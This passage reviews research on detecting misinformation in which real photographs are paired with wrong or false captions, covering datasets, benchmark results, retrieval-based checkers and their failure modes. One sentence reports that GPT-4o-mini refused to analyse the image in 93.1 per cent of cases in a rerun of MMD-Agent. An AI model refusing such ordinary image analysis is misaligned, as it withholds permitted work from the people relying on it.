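Real similarities are also much lower than the invented ones. In a large set of news photographs, the median CLIP similarity was 0.27 for genuine pairs and 0.19 for mismatched ones. These give D values of 0.73 and 0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nearly every pair. A working system has to set its threshold from labelled examples, and the CLIP scores in Gallegos Carvajal and colleagues' audit suggest that a threshold set on one dataset may fail on another.

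Ai and colleagues allow a different measure of similarity, where one model describes the picture in words and another judges whether the description implies the caption. This would handle negation and detail better, but it would not help with the flood post, because the description "cars standing in brown water on a shopping street" neither implies nor contradicts that the year is 2022.

### COSMOS: two captions for one picture

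*COSMOS* (2021), an early system by Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, takes a picture and two captions that have appeared with it in different places, rather than judging a single caption. It flags the picture if both captions describe the same object in it but mean different things. Captions about different objects, such as a man in the foreground and the building behind him, can differ without conflict.

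Training needed no examples of misinformation. The researchers collected about 200,000 pictures with 450,000 captions, mostly from news sites, and used 160,000 of the pictures for training. An object detector identified up to ten regions in each picture, and the model learned to score the picture's own caption higher than a random one from elsewhere. A caption's score was that of its best-matching region, so the model also learned which object the caption was about.

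At test time, the system finds the image region that best matches each caption and divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.5, it treats the captions as describing the same object. A separate language model then scores how similar the captions are in meaning, and a score below 0.5 counts as a conflict.

On 1,700 test pictures, half of them out of context, the system was 85 per cent accurate. Comparing the captions alone gave 77 per cent, and three earlier fake news detectors adapted to the task reached 63 to 71 per cent. Using the pictures therefore improved accuracy, though the model linked captions to objects only loosely. On a separate dataset with known answers, the region it chose overlapped the correct one by only 0.27 on average. Changing the text encoder raised the final accuracy from 76 to 85 per cent but hardly affected how well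 the model matched captions to pictures, so better matching cannot explain the whole gain.

The flood post would probably pass. Its original 2014 caption and its false 2022 caption both describe water in a street, so they would match the same region of the image and have similar meanings. Aneja and colleagues made such cases harder to detect by replacing names with general words before the model processed the captions. For example, "Granby" became "location". If the comparison of meanings used the same cleaned captions, as their description implies, two captions that differed only in the town would be almost identical.

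The system also needs a second caption, which someone has to find by searching, and it does not identify which caption is false, or whether both are. It is best understood as a way to sort reverse image search results so that a person reads the conflicting captions first.

### NewsCLIPpings: real photographs with the wrong captions

Most users see one picture and one caption. Training detectors for that case requires many mismatched pairs, and researchers have changed how they make them as each method produced pairs that were too easy to detect.

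| Dataset | Year | How the mismatches were made |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | 2017 | Random caption from another picture |
| MEIR | 2018 | Names of people, organisations and places swapped in the caption |
| TamperedNews | 2020 | Names swapped in the article |
| NewsCLIPpings | 2021 | Software searches for a convincing wrong picture |
| Twitter-COMMs | 2022 | Random pictures and searched ones, from tweets |

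*NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) found flaws in the older methods of creating mismatched examples. Random mismatches were so obvious that CLIP, with no training on news, picked the right picture out of five 97.4 per cent of the time. Swapped names left traces in the text. A language model that read only the names in TamperedNews picked the genuine article out of two 90 per cent of the time for one set about people, compared with 93 per cent for the original system, which also used the picture. For a set about outdoor places, the language model scored 96 per cent and the original system 76, so the picture was unnecessary.

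They therefore left both the photographs and the captions unedited. Starting from news photographs published by the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*, they took each caption and searched for another photograph that could pass as its illustration. They used four kinds of search:

- a photograph that CLIP rates as similar to the caption
- a photograph whose own caption is similar
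- a photograph of the same person in a different context
- a photograph of the same kind of scene at a different event

The two items had to be dated at least 30 days apart. Except in the search by person, their captions could not share any named person, place or organisation, which prevented accidental true matches. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami, one search returned an image of flooding in New York and another returned an image of a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. The flood post also pairs a caption with an image of a different event.

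The genuine photographs still tended to have higher CLIP scores, so the researchers discarded pairs until the wrong picture scored at least as high as the right one in half of the cases, which left CLIP no better than chance at choosing between them. The remaining set has 988,283 pairs. Each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a model cannot find the answer from the text alone. Most later studies use a smaller version of 85,360 pairs, drawn equally from the four kinds of search.

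The table shows the results on the mixed version in 2021, as percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| | All pairs | Genuine | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, picture only | 52.9 | – | – |
| CLIP trained on the mixed version | 60.2 | 70.1 | 50.4 |
| CLIP trained on all the data | 66.1 | 75.7 | 56.5 |
| People, on a sample of 200 | 65.6 | 96.2 | 35.0 |

Participants accepted about two thirds of the mismatched pairs. Luo and colleagues read this as evidence that software can now automatically find images that mislead people when paired with a caption. The result is fair evidence of that, but weaker evidence that people are gullible, because the question was whether the image *could* belong to the caption, and "yes" is a reasonable answer for a plausible wrong image. The researchers also told participants not to use a search engine. When participants said a search would help, their answers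 were right 58.9 per cent of the time, against 76.0 per cent for the rest, so they had some sense of when they were likely to be wrong.

Two later systems tried to improve detection without searching the web. The first, described in *Interpretable Multimodal Out-of-Context Detection with Soft Logic Regularization* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), splits the caption into phrases and judges each against the picture. Its training rule treats a caption as genuine only if every phrase is, so it multiplies the phrases' probabilities. If three phrases have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of being genuine (invented figures), the caption's probability is about 0.16, mainly because of the third phrase. This method raised CLIP's accuracy from 67.3 to 70.5 per cent. The dataset has no labels for phrases, so the only evidence that the system identifies the right ones is a set of selected examples.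 In the flood caption, the false phrases would be the town and the date, which a model can judge only if it recognises the street.

Shalabi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Text Out-Of-Context Detection Using Synthetic Multimodal Misinformation*, use one model to write a new caption for the picture and another to generate a new picture from the original caption. A detector then estimates whether the originals agree with the generated versions. They argue that web searches are expensive and may return too little reliable information early in a news story, which is a good reason to want such a detector. But for the flood post, the generated caption would describe a flooded street and the generated picture would show one, so all four items would agree.

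### Does the progress measure similarity or truth?

By 2024, scores on NewsCLIPpings had risen to about 90 per cent. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) examined what the systems had learned by comparing them with a deliberately simple method called MUSE. MUSE measures the CLIP similarity between each pair of four items: the picture, the caption, a picture that a web search finds for the caption, and a text that a web search finds for the picture. A small standard classifier then uses the six similarity scores to judge whether the picture and caption belong together.

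Using only the similarity between the picture and its caption, MUSE was 80.7 per cent accurate on NewsCLIPpings, about 15 points above both the best CLIP model in the 2021 table and the people in the same test. This is surprising because the dataset's creators had discarded pairs until CLIP similarity was useless for detection. However, they used a small version of CLIP, while Papadopoulos and colleagues used a larger one. The filtering probably worked only against models much like the one used to do it.

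All six numbers together gave 90.0 per cent, above the 88.4 per cent of SNIFFER, a system built on a large language model. AITR, a more elaborate model that also used the six numbers, reached 93.3 per cent. A version of MUSE trained on only 710 pairs still did well, which suggests that the pattern is very simple. The genuine photographs come from four major news sites, so a search for the caption often returns the same photograph. A system can therefore use high similarity to label a pair genuine without working out what the picture shows.

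The results were different on VERITE, a dataset the same group built from fact-checkers' cases. The table gives the percentage of each kind of pair that the systems labelled correctly.

| | Genuine | Out of context (true caption, wrong picture) | Miscaptioned (real picture, false caption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 89.9 | 70.8 | 12.4 |
| AITR | 92.3 | 69.2 | 13.0 |

MUSE flagged 10.1 per cent of the genuine picture-caption pairs and 12.4 per cent of the miscaptioned ones, so it detected miscaptioned pictures hardly better than random flagging would. The median similarity between picture and caption was 0.31 for genuine pairs and 0.29 for miscaptioned ones. Changing a date or a name in a caption leaves its general meaning, and so its embedding, almost the same.

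Another of the six numbers, the similarity between a caption and the texts found on the web, was higher for false captions (median 0.46) than for true ones (0.32), when it should have been lower. A plausible reason is that the web holds many copies of a widely shared false caption, including in articles that debunk it. A classifier that learned from NewsCLIPpings to treat agreement with the web as a sign of a genuine caption would therefore label a false caption genuine because it had spread.

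Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend testing on human-labelled cases, adding miscaptioned pictures to the training data, and designing tests that show whether a model reasons about facts. Their strongest evidence is the comparison between two kinds of image-caption pair, because the same trained model did well on one and failed on the other. However, their evidence covers systems only up to 2024 and does not show that every system with a high score on NewsCLIPpings relies on similarity.

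Later work partly supports them. *COVE* (2025) uses the pattern explicitly, with rules such as accepting a caption that exactly matches one found on the web with the same picture. These rules can decide some cases on their own, especially when the picture or caption comes directly from a newspaper. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a benchmark in Nepali and English, found that text alone was often enough to identify its out-of-context posts, largely because of how the benchmark was built.

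The closest thing to a reply is an October 2026 rerun in *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026), which tested MUSE and AITR alongside newer systems, including TRUST-VL, a specialised vision-language model from 2025, and Ni's own SAFE-MR. One test set was XFacta, which contains 2,400 recent real posts with edited pictures, mismatched pictures and misleading text. The figures are the percentages of posts labelled correctly, and the bottom row gives the score for labelling every post misleading.

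| System | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE | XFacta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 86.8 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| AITR | 88.2 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| TRUST-VL | 90.1 | 74.0 | 83.4 |
| SAFE-MR | 91.5 | 77.4 | 86.4 |
| Always answers "misleading" | 50.0 | 66.2 | 50.0 |

MUSE is within five points of the best system on NewsCLIPpings but 15 points behind on XFacta. The newer systems must be using something besides overall similarity, and this mostly doesn't show up on the older benchmark. This answers part of the complaint about progress and confirms the complaint about NewsCLIPpings. The scores on VERITE are less impressive than they look, since MUSE scores only 1.3 points higher than always giving the same answer.

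The gaps between the methods are uncertain. MUSE and AITR scored 90.0 and 93.3 per cent on NewsCLIPpings in their creators' tests, but 86.8 and 88.2 in Ni's, which used a different split of the data. AITR's original score is higher than SAFE-MR's. Ni also reports no margins of error, so the large gaps on XFacta are more reliable than the small ones on NewsCLIPpings.

Another test removed all outside evidence from 600 posts drawn equally from the three benchmarks. All four systems' accuracy fell, from 77–85 per cent to 60–64 per cent. SAFE-MR's lead over a similar but simpler model shrank from 4.1 points to 0.8. Ni illustrates the reason with an aerial photograph of the 2018 flood in Mabi, Japan, with an invented caption about a 2025 flood elsewhere. A news report confirming a flood in the location the caption names would match the topic but would not show where the photograph came from.

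### M2-Verify: claims about scientific figures

Consistency is more useful when the image contains the answer. For example, a chart can show whether one drug worked better than another, without a web search. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 469,264 claims built on this principle. Each claim comes with a figure and its caption from a scientific paper, and the task is to decide whether they support it. About 16,000 of the claims are medical and the rest come from other sciences.

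The researchers used a language model to extract the claims a paper drew from a figure, which they treated as supported, and then to alter claims to make refuted ones. The medical alterations fall into seven types, such as changing a number or moving a finding to a neighbouring part of the body. One X-ray shows part of a gastric balloon in the duodenum, just below the stomach. A model that confused the two organs accepted a false claim about the balloon's position.

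The test covered twelve models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest macro-F1 on the medical claims, at 73.0 per cent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the highest on the other sciences, at 68.1 per cent. Six open models were also scored separately on each type of medical alteration, and the table shows two of them.

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
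| Normal finding presented as abnormal, or the reverse | 85.8 | 60.0 |
| Number changed | 79.0 | 37.7 |
| Finding moved to neighbouring anatomy | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| Comparison reversed | 48.2 | 21.4 |

Subtle alterations were much harder to catch, which agrees with MUSE's failure on miscaptioned pictures. A reversed comparison, such as "B is larger than A" for "A is larger than B", uses the same words as the original. Some groups of claims are small, however. The scores for reversed comparisons are all consistent with a group of only 56 claims, so a difference of a few points there is not meaningful.

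InternVL3-8B was 76.8 per cent accurate on the medical set as a whole but caught few alterations of most types, so it must have accepted most claims, including false ones. The people in the NewsCLIPpings test had the same tendency, as did MUSE on VERITE. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, so a user who relies on such a checker to catch errors should look at its score on false items.

The labels also have limits. When two experts judged the same claims without seeing the reference answers, they agreed on 79.6 per cent of the general science claims and 65.4 per cent of the medical ones. Experts who saw the reference labels accepted 79.2 per cent of them in general science and 84.9 per cent in medicine. Some of the answers marked as model mistakes will therefore be defensible.

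Ansari and colleagues had also discarded medical claims that a model could verify from the caption alone. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.1 per cent on the medical set without the figure, only slightly below its 70.4 per cent with it. GPT-4o-mini's score dropped much more without the figure, from 73.0 to 56.4 per cent. As with NewsCLIPpings, filtering out items that were easy for one model did not make the rest hard for another. In general science, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score did fall substantially without the figure, by 16 points.

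Training on the benchmark raised scores considerably, by up to 28.9 points in mathematics for one Llama model. The models can therefore learn the task as the benchmark defines it, but they may not have learned to read figures better. The same method altered the claims in both the training and the test data, so a model could have learned to recognize the patterns that method leaves. A test on errors that scientists made themselves would help to distinguish these explanations.

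None of the 12 models was among the strongest available in late 2026. The two from OpenAI were small versions released in 2024 and 2025. Ni used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to draft labels for evidence. These scores come from smaller and older models, so they are a poor guide to how the best current ones would perform.

### From laboratory mismatches to images misused by people

The main difference is how the image and caption are paired. Software that builds a dataset takes a caption written for one photograph and attaches it to another. Someone who wants to mislead can instead choose a striking photograph and write a caption to suit it, which almost automatically makes the two fit closely. MUSE and AITR failed on pairs of this kind. A person who reuses a photograph of one flood to illustrate another will also choose one that looks right.

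Luo and colleagues matched each of their kinds of search to real cases from fact-checking sites, so the automatic mismatches resemble ones that people make, but a few examples cannot show how often people make them. The material also comes from only four news organisations, all English-language. Genuine news captions often mention people whom the photograph does not show, so a missing person is weak evidence of a mismatch. CLIP missed one mismatched pair in which the caption named Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally and the photograph showed only Romney. A detector tuned on news captions may learn rules that do not hold for social media posts, where the text is usually less formal and may not describe the picture at all.

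For these reasons, a high score on automatically generated mismatches is weak evidence that a detector would catch misused images. A low score is more informative, because a detector that cannot recognize mismatches assembled by software is unlikely to do better against someone who picks the picture with care. The finding about people probably also applies to deliberate misuse. They accepted most of the wrong pictures that a simple search had found, and deliberately chosen pictures should fool them at least as often when they do not look anything up.

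In 2021, Luo and colleagues argued that nobody could immediately use their method for targeted deception, because someone would still have to write suitable captions by hand or generate them with less reliable software. That argument no longer holds, because language models now write such captions easily. A dataset built today could start with a false story, have a model write the caption, and then search for a matching photograph, which would be closer to what a propagandist does.

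Such a dataset would also need genuine posts with poorly fitting pictures, like the hospital story with the stethoscope, as often as people post them. Without those, a detector can treat every poorly fitting picture as suspicious without lowering its test score.

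## Experiments with retrieved evidence and vision-language models

Checking the flood post requires outside evidence, and since 2021 researchers have built many systems that search the web for it. They have run experiments to measure how much searching helps, and in some of the newer experiments they also score the evidence a system finds.

### How a system checks the flood photo

Most systems follow roughly the same procedure, although some merge or repeat steps:

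1. The system extracts the implied claim, "this photograph shows the town during the 2022 flood".
2. It searches by image. A reverse image search returns pages with the same picture or a similar one, and with luck the 2014 story is among them.
3. It searches by text. Queries about the town and the 2022 flood return news reports of the real event, some with other photographs.
4. It selects the passages most likely to help, because the searches return far more text than it can use.
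5. It compares the claim with the evidence. The 2014 story gives an earlier date and a different place.
6. It gives the verdict "out of context", with a justification that cites the 2014 story.

Ai and colleagues write the selection in the fourth step as a ranking by similarity:

r(c) = the K documents d with the highest sim(q(c), k(d))

Here c is the claim, and q and k are the encoders that turn the claim and each document into embeddings. In an invented example, K is 2, and the similarity to the flood claim is 0.9 for a 2022 news report, 0.8 for a weather service's page about the same flood and 0.5 for the 2014 story. The system keeps the two pages that confirm the flood and drops the 2014 story, the only one that could correct the post. In *Take It All*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by reserving five of their system's ten evidence slots for material it finds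 through images.

Text search has a similar weakness. *REVEAL* (2026) describes a "semantic gap" between the neutral wording of claims and the more adversarial wording of the articles that debunk them. A search for pages that resemble a claim can therefore miss the pages that refute it.

### Checking captions against the web in 2021

Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz (2021), in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking*, built an early system of this kind and tested it on NewsCLIPpings, the dataset of real news photographs with the wrong captions. The system ran a reverse image search on each picture and collected titles and captions from up to 20 pages, along with names the search engine associated with the picture. It also searched for the caption and collected up to ten pictures. The model then compared the caption with the retrieved text and the picture with the retrieved pictures,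 using attention to give more weight to relevant items. It also used CLIP's output for the original picture and caption.

The system was 84.7 per cent accurate, against 66.1 for CLIP without evidence and 70.6 for a simpler model that averaged all the evidence, relevant or not. An early version was 73.5 per cent accurate, and this fell to 57.4 without the text evidence from web pages and to 62.5 without the pictures. Rescaling each component's output during training raised the same version from 73.5 to 84.2, so the result also depended heavily on engineering.

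A search for a genuine pair can return the article it came from, so a model could learn to treat a missing article as a sign of a mismatch. To test this, Abdelnabi and colleagues removed exact matches from the same website for genuine pairs. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 80.3 per cent, though other improvements later made up the loss. Copies on other websites remained, so part of the gain from evidence probably came from finding the right photograph again, as with MUSE.

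The researchers also showed the evidence to eight crowd workers, who judged 100 pairs and were not allowed to search for more. The workers averaged 81.0 per cent, and the system scored 80 per cent on the same pairs. The workers' average was well above that of people without evidence in Luo and colleagues' test, although the pairs were different. The workers found 12.3 per cent of the pairs hard to verify. For some of these, the reverse image search had not found the picture, and the system also did poorly on them.

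In a second study, workers who saw the evidence the model had weighted most heavily averaged 86.2 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for those who saw the evidence it had weighted least. The system could therefore help choose what a human checker reads first. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not come across sources that contradicted one another, but such sources are likely to be more common when a false caption has spread widely.

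### MMFakeBench and LEMMA

By 2024, researchers were testing general vision-language models on misinformation detection without training them for it. MMFakeBench, which Liu and colleagues released that year, has 11,000 picture-text pairs, about 70 per cent of them misinformation. The fault can lie in the text, the picture or the match between them. On the 1,000 validation pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4V had a macro-F1 of 72.3, while people scored 54.9. Two other models scored exactly what they would have by always answering "fake". These results are now dated. The benchmark is also a weak test of fact-checking, because Lin and colleagues later trained models that solved it from the text or the pictures alone.

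Liu and colleagues also introduced MMD-Agent, which prompts a model to check the text against Wikipedia, look for signs of manipulation in the picture, and then compare the two. It raised some models' scores, including GPT-4V's to 74.0, but lowered others. A rerun with GPT-4o-mini in *MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the results were mixed. The model refused to analyse the image in 93.1 per cent of cases, and the Wikipedia search returned insufficient evidence for 54.6 per cent of queries. Wikipedia would be little help with the flood post either, since it is unlikely to have an article about one photograph of a high street.

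Shopnil and colleagues' system searches the web and reached an F1 of 81.65, which they present as an improvement on GPT-4V's 74.0, but the two figures are not comparable. Their F1 covers only the "misinformation" label, while GPT-4V's must be an average over both labels, because its precision and recall would otherwise imply an accuracy of about 61 per cent instead of the reported 75.6. Recalculated as a macro-F1, their score is about 71.5, slightly below that of GPT-4V without any special prompting. A system that always answered "misinformation" would score 82.4 on their measure. They found this weakness when a stripped-down version that flagged nearly everything got their highest F1, and they report balanced accuracy as a check. When both systems used GPT-4o-mini, theirs beat MMD-Agent by less than two points of macro-F1.

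In their tests, searching the web raised the share of false texts that the system caught from 68.7 to 84.3 per cent, but lowered the share of genuine posts that it accepted from 76.3 to 65.7 per cent.

Tan (2026), in *Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, tested GPT-4o on a harder version of the task, in which the model must also identify where the fault lies. A single-step prompt with clear label definitions scored a macro-F1 of 63.4, compared with 57.3 for MMD-Agent. Adding Wikipedia evidence to this prompt raised the score to 65.2. Tan then had GPT-4o work through 700 labelled examples and write a short notebook of rules, such as checking whether a caption is false before calling the pair a mismatch. With both the notebook and Wikipedia, the score was 73.2. However, some of the rules may describe how this benchmark assigns its labels rather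 than how to check facts in general.

LEMMA, a 2024 system by Xuan and colleagues, gave GPT-4V the results of text and image searches. On a set of Twitter posts, its accuracy was 0.824, compared with 0.757 for GPT-4V alone and 0.781 for LEMMA without image search. Image search accounted for about two thirds of the gain over GPT-4V alone. LEMMA did much worse when other researchers later reran it on newer posts, with a smaller model and stricter rules about which sources it could use.

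### AVerImaTeC and the 2026 shared task

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built the *AVerImaTeC* dataset to score the evidence itself, which none of these tests did. It contains 1,297 real-world claims with images, taken from fact-checking articles. Annotators recorded each check as a series of questions and answers, about three per claim, using web evidence from before the claim. For the flood post, the questions might be "Where did this photograph first appear?" and "Did the town flood in 2022?" The verdict can be "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting/cherry-picking". Agreement between annotators on the verdict was 0.742, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

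*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on the dataset. Six teams submitted systems for the final test of 352 claims. So that no team had to pay for searches, the organisers provided a store of web pages, built from searches related to each claim and excluding fact-checking sites. They also added pages found with deliberately misleading queries, with altered names, dates or events, to imitate the clutter of the open web.

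A verdict counts as correct only if the system's evidence score, the share of the annotators' evidence items that it retrieved, is at least 0.3. This stops a system from scoring well by always answering "refuted", which is the correct label for 78.1 per cent of the test claims.

*VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, VILLAIN, which uses several vision-language agents to analyse the evidence, write questions and answers, and choose the verdict. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026) describes a much simpler system that makes one model query per claim and one reverse image search per picture. The table compares these two with the system by Upravitelev and colleagues, *REVEAL* and the organisers' baseline. The last column gives the score on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence".

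| System | Main model | Evidence found | Overall score | "Not enough evidence" claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN (1st) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.546 | 0.00 |
| Upravitelev and colleagues (2nd) | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.537 | 0.05 |
| Drchal (3rd) | GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.347 | 0.14 |
| REVEAL (5th) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.28 | 0.236 | 0.05 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.114 | 0.19 |

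Only three claims separate first and second place. VILLAIN used the older of the two Gemini models but found more evidence, partly through better page scraping, so better retrieval seems to have made up for a weaker model. The organisers had extracted usable text from only about 64 per cent of the addresses in the main part of their test store. The winning team scraped the pages again with software that controls a real browser and gained 24.4 per cent more text about the claims. Drchal's team added a second reverse image search engine, and Cao and colleagues list using several engines as one of the main lessons, because a single engine may find nothing for a picture.

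All the systems did badly when the right answer was "not enough evidence", and the winner got none of these claims right. There were only about 21 of them, so the differences between systems are unreliable. Failing on these claims is a serious weakness for a tool that will be used on posts like a previously unpublished flood photograph, where the correct response is to report that the origin is unknown.

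The automatic scores for evidence are doubtful. Five teams rated samples of one another's evidence for how fully it covered the annotators' reference evidence. Two people's ratings of the same evidence correlated at 0.50, but a person's rating and the automatic score correlated at only 0.31, and at 0.06 for VILLAIN. VILLAIN submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included the claim's picture, which the human raters often thought unnecessary. The human ratings still put the systems in largely the same order as the automatic scores did, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual evidence scores.

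Upravitelev and colleagues also measured how the evidence rule affected their own system's score on the 152 development claims. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system labelled 90.1 per cent of the claims correctly, but its score fell to 44.7 when its evidence also had to be adequate. Labelling every claim "refuted" would have been correct for 92.8 per cent of them. The 44.7 probably underrates the system, which could have reached the right verdict through good evidence that the annotators had not recorded.

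The same pipeline scored only 30.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model did much better, but because it also wrote the questions and interpreted the images, we can't attribute the gain to one skill. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 date from late 2025, and none of these teams tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Speed is another obstacle. A version with Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, took 475 seconds per claim on one high-end graphics processor. Shrinking the pictures to an eighth of their size cut this to 76 seconds and lowered the score only from 33.6 to 33.1. Upravitelev and colleagues consider even 76 seconds too long for practical use, although they had not tried common ways to speed up the software.

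### Errors of retrieval

A low score can mean that a system failed to find the evidence, misread the picture or drew the wrong conclusion. To tell these failures apart, researchers can give the same model different inputs. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this with real social media posts that the fact-checking site Snopes examined between 2017 and 2024. The main test has 1,268 posts labelled true, false or unproven. The researchers removed claims for which the picture did not matter, as well as pictures stamped with words such as "fake".

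One study tested GPT-4o-mini without evidence and then with the evidence linked in the Snopes articles. It also tested three systems, all using the same model, that had to find their own evidence on the web. These systems could not use major fact-checking sites or anything published on or after the date of the fact-check.

| Input or system | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30.6 | 26.3 |
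| Text and picture | 34.5 | 30.4 |
| Text and supplied evidence | 84.5 | 67.8 |
| Text, picture and supplied evidence | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| AgentFact, the researchers' system, with web search | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| DEFAME, with web search | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| LEMMA, with web search | 42.1 | 39.9 |
| Always answers "false" (estimate) | about 64 | about 26 |

The estimate in the bottom row is based on the model's scores on each label, which imply that roughly 64 per cent of the posts are false. None of the three systems that searched the web beat this estimate on accuracy, though all of them clearly beat it on macro-F1.

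The 27-point gap between supplied evidence and AgentFact's searches is the best available estimate of how much failed retrieval lowers performance, but it is probably too high because the supplied evidence is unusually good. A journalist had already found the decisive source, and a language model had extracted a description of it from the finished fact-check. Some of those descriptions may contain hints of the verdict, which would make them a mild form of leaked evidence.

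Removing parts of a retrieval system gives a second estimate. When Xu and colleagues removed text search from an earlier version of AgentFact, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 37.3 per cent, while removing image search and analysis lowered it to 53.4. In Upravitelev and colleagues' open-model version, the most important component was a search that compared stored pictures with a combination of the claim's picture, the claim's text and a generated question. Without it, the score dropped from 33.6 to 11.8, and the system labelled 69 development claims "not enough evidence" when only six deserved that label.

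### Errors in reading pictures

In the RW-Post test, adding the picture to the supplied evidence barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores and lowered those of two small open models. One reason may be that the written evidence already describes what the picture shows. For the flood post, the picture adds little to a sentence such as "the photograph first appeared in a 2014 story about a flood elsewhere".

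*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (April 2026) examined this more closely using written claims from the MOCHEG dataset. All four models received the correct text evidence. The table shows their accuracy with the text alone, with the text and a picture the fact-checkers had used, and with the text and a picture found by a search.

| Model | Text evidence only | With the fact-checkers' picture | With a retrieved picture |
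|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 49.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 62.0 | 59.6 |

Adding images lowered every score, though by less than one point for each of the two strongest models when the images came from the fact-checkers. Retrieved images lowered scores more, especially Llama's. This suggests that images often add nothing and that irrelevant ones can distract a model.

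The researchers then looked at the 112 validation claims for which adding the picture changed whether GPT-4o was right. The picture led it to correct 51 answers and to get 61 wrong that it had previously got right. Two annotators judged that only 32 of the 112 pictures were necessary, and the necessary ones were more likely to have helped. One necessary picture was a frame from *The Simpsons* in which the mayor cancels a trip to the Bahamas. The claim was about that scene, but the written evidence was about a real mayor who had travelled to Mexico. Most of the unnecessary pictures repeated the text or were irrelevant, such as a plain portrait of someone the claim mentioned.

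Their remedy uses one model to write a short analysis of whether the picture is needed, and a second to read that analysis and give the verdict. With retrieved evidence, this was 54.6 per cent accurate, compared with 47.7 per cent for the second model alone. Deleting the pictures that the first model classified as unnecessary raised accuracy only to 49.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from the written analysis.

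These results apply to written claims, for which a picture is optional evidence. Checking the flood post requires the picture, because the claim is about it. Even then, the picture may matter mostly as a search query, because once a reverse image search has found the 2014 story, the model mainly has to read text.

### Errors of reasoning

Models still make mistakes when they have the right evidence. GPT-4o was wrong on about 36 per cent of the MOCHEG claims in the table, and GPT-4o-mini was wrong about 16 per cent of the time on RW-Post. Bad reasoning doesn't explain all of these errors, since some labels are disputable and a picture or passage may not contain everything the journalist knew.

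Uncertain cases were the hardest. GPT-4o-mini recognised 49.3 per cent of RW-Post's unproven claims without evidence but only 31.0 per cent with it, although evidence raised its recognition of false claims from 7.5 to 84.0 per cent. The evidence seems to have made the model more likely to give a definite verdict. Systems in the shared task also rarely gave "not enough evidence" correctly.

A system can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. One RW-Post claim was that a photograph showed 26 corrupt Chinese politicians shortly before their execution. AgentFact correctly answered "false", but its main evidence was a search page of stock photographs of death row inmates. The human fact-checker had found the original caption, which showed that the picture was of convicted criminals at a 2004 sentencing rally in Wenzhou. Three annotators rated explanations for 40 posts on a scale from 0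 to 1, where 1 means no unsupported reasoning. AgentFact averaged 0.77, LEMMA 0.45 and the reference explanations 0.97.

Claims that need many sources may also be harder to check. Xu and Ding (2025), in *MMM-Fact*, collected 125,449 English-language statements and sorted them by the number of sources cited. GPT-4's F1 was 0.776 for statements with one to five sources, 0.699 for six to ten and 0.694 for more than ten. The F1 of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, fell much further, from 0.712 to 0.401.

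But the number of sources is a crude measure of difficulty. A journalist might cite twelve pages for a simple claim, or one archive photograph that took a week to find. The flood post would be in the easiest group if its only source were the 2014 story. Much of the data also comes from the financial news site Nasdaq, so the results are weaker evidence about viral pictures than the size of the dataset suggests.

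Xu and Ding found that adding MMM-Fact's pictures improved most scores, which seems to conflict with the MOCHEG results. But they took the pictures from the published articles, where an illustration may show the verdict, and they do not describe a filter for such pictures like the one in RW-Post. The evidence passages are also sentences from those articles, so MMM-Fact probably contains a lot of leaked evidence.

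### Claims in memes and video

In 2023, Akhtar and colleagues stressed two gaps that come before any verdict: extracting the claim from a meme or clip, and finding evidence about audio and video. The newer benchmarks mostly don't test the first. AVerImaTeC supplies claims that people wrote out to make sense on their own. RW-Post includes the original post but also gives systems the claim. A system given "this photograph shows the town in 2022" doesn't have to do the most difficult part of understanding the flood post, so a good score on these benchmarks is no evidence that it could have worked out the claim itself.

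RW-Post could still help researchers study claim extraction, because it pairs posts with the claims that fact-checkers identified in them. Researchers could hide the claim, ask a model to write it from the post, and compare the two versions. They would also need to score the verdicts again using the model's claims, since a small change in wording can change the verdict.

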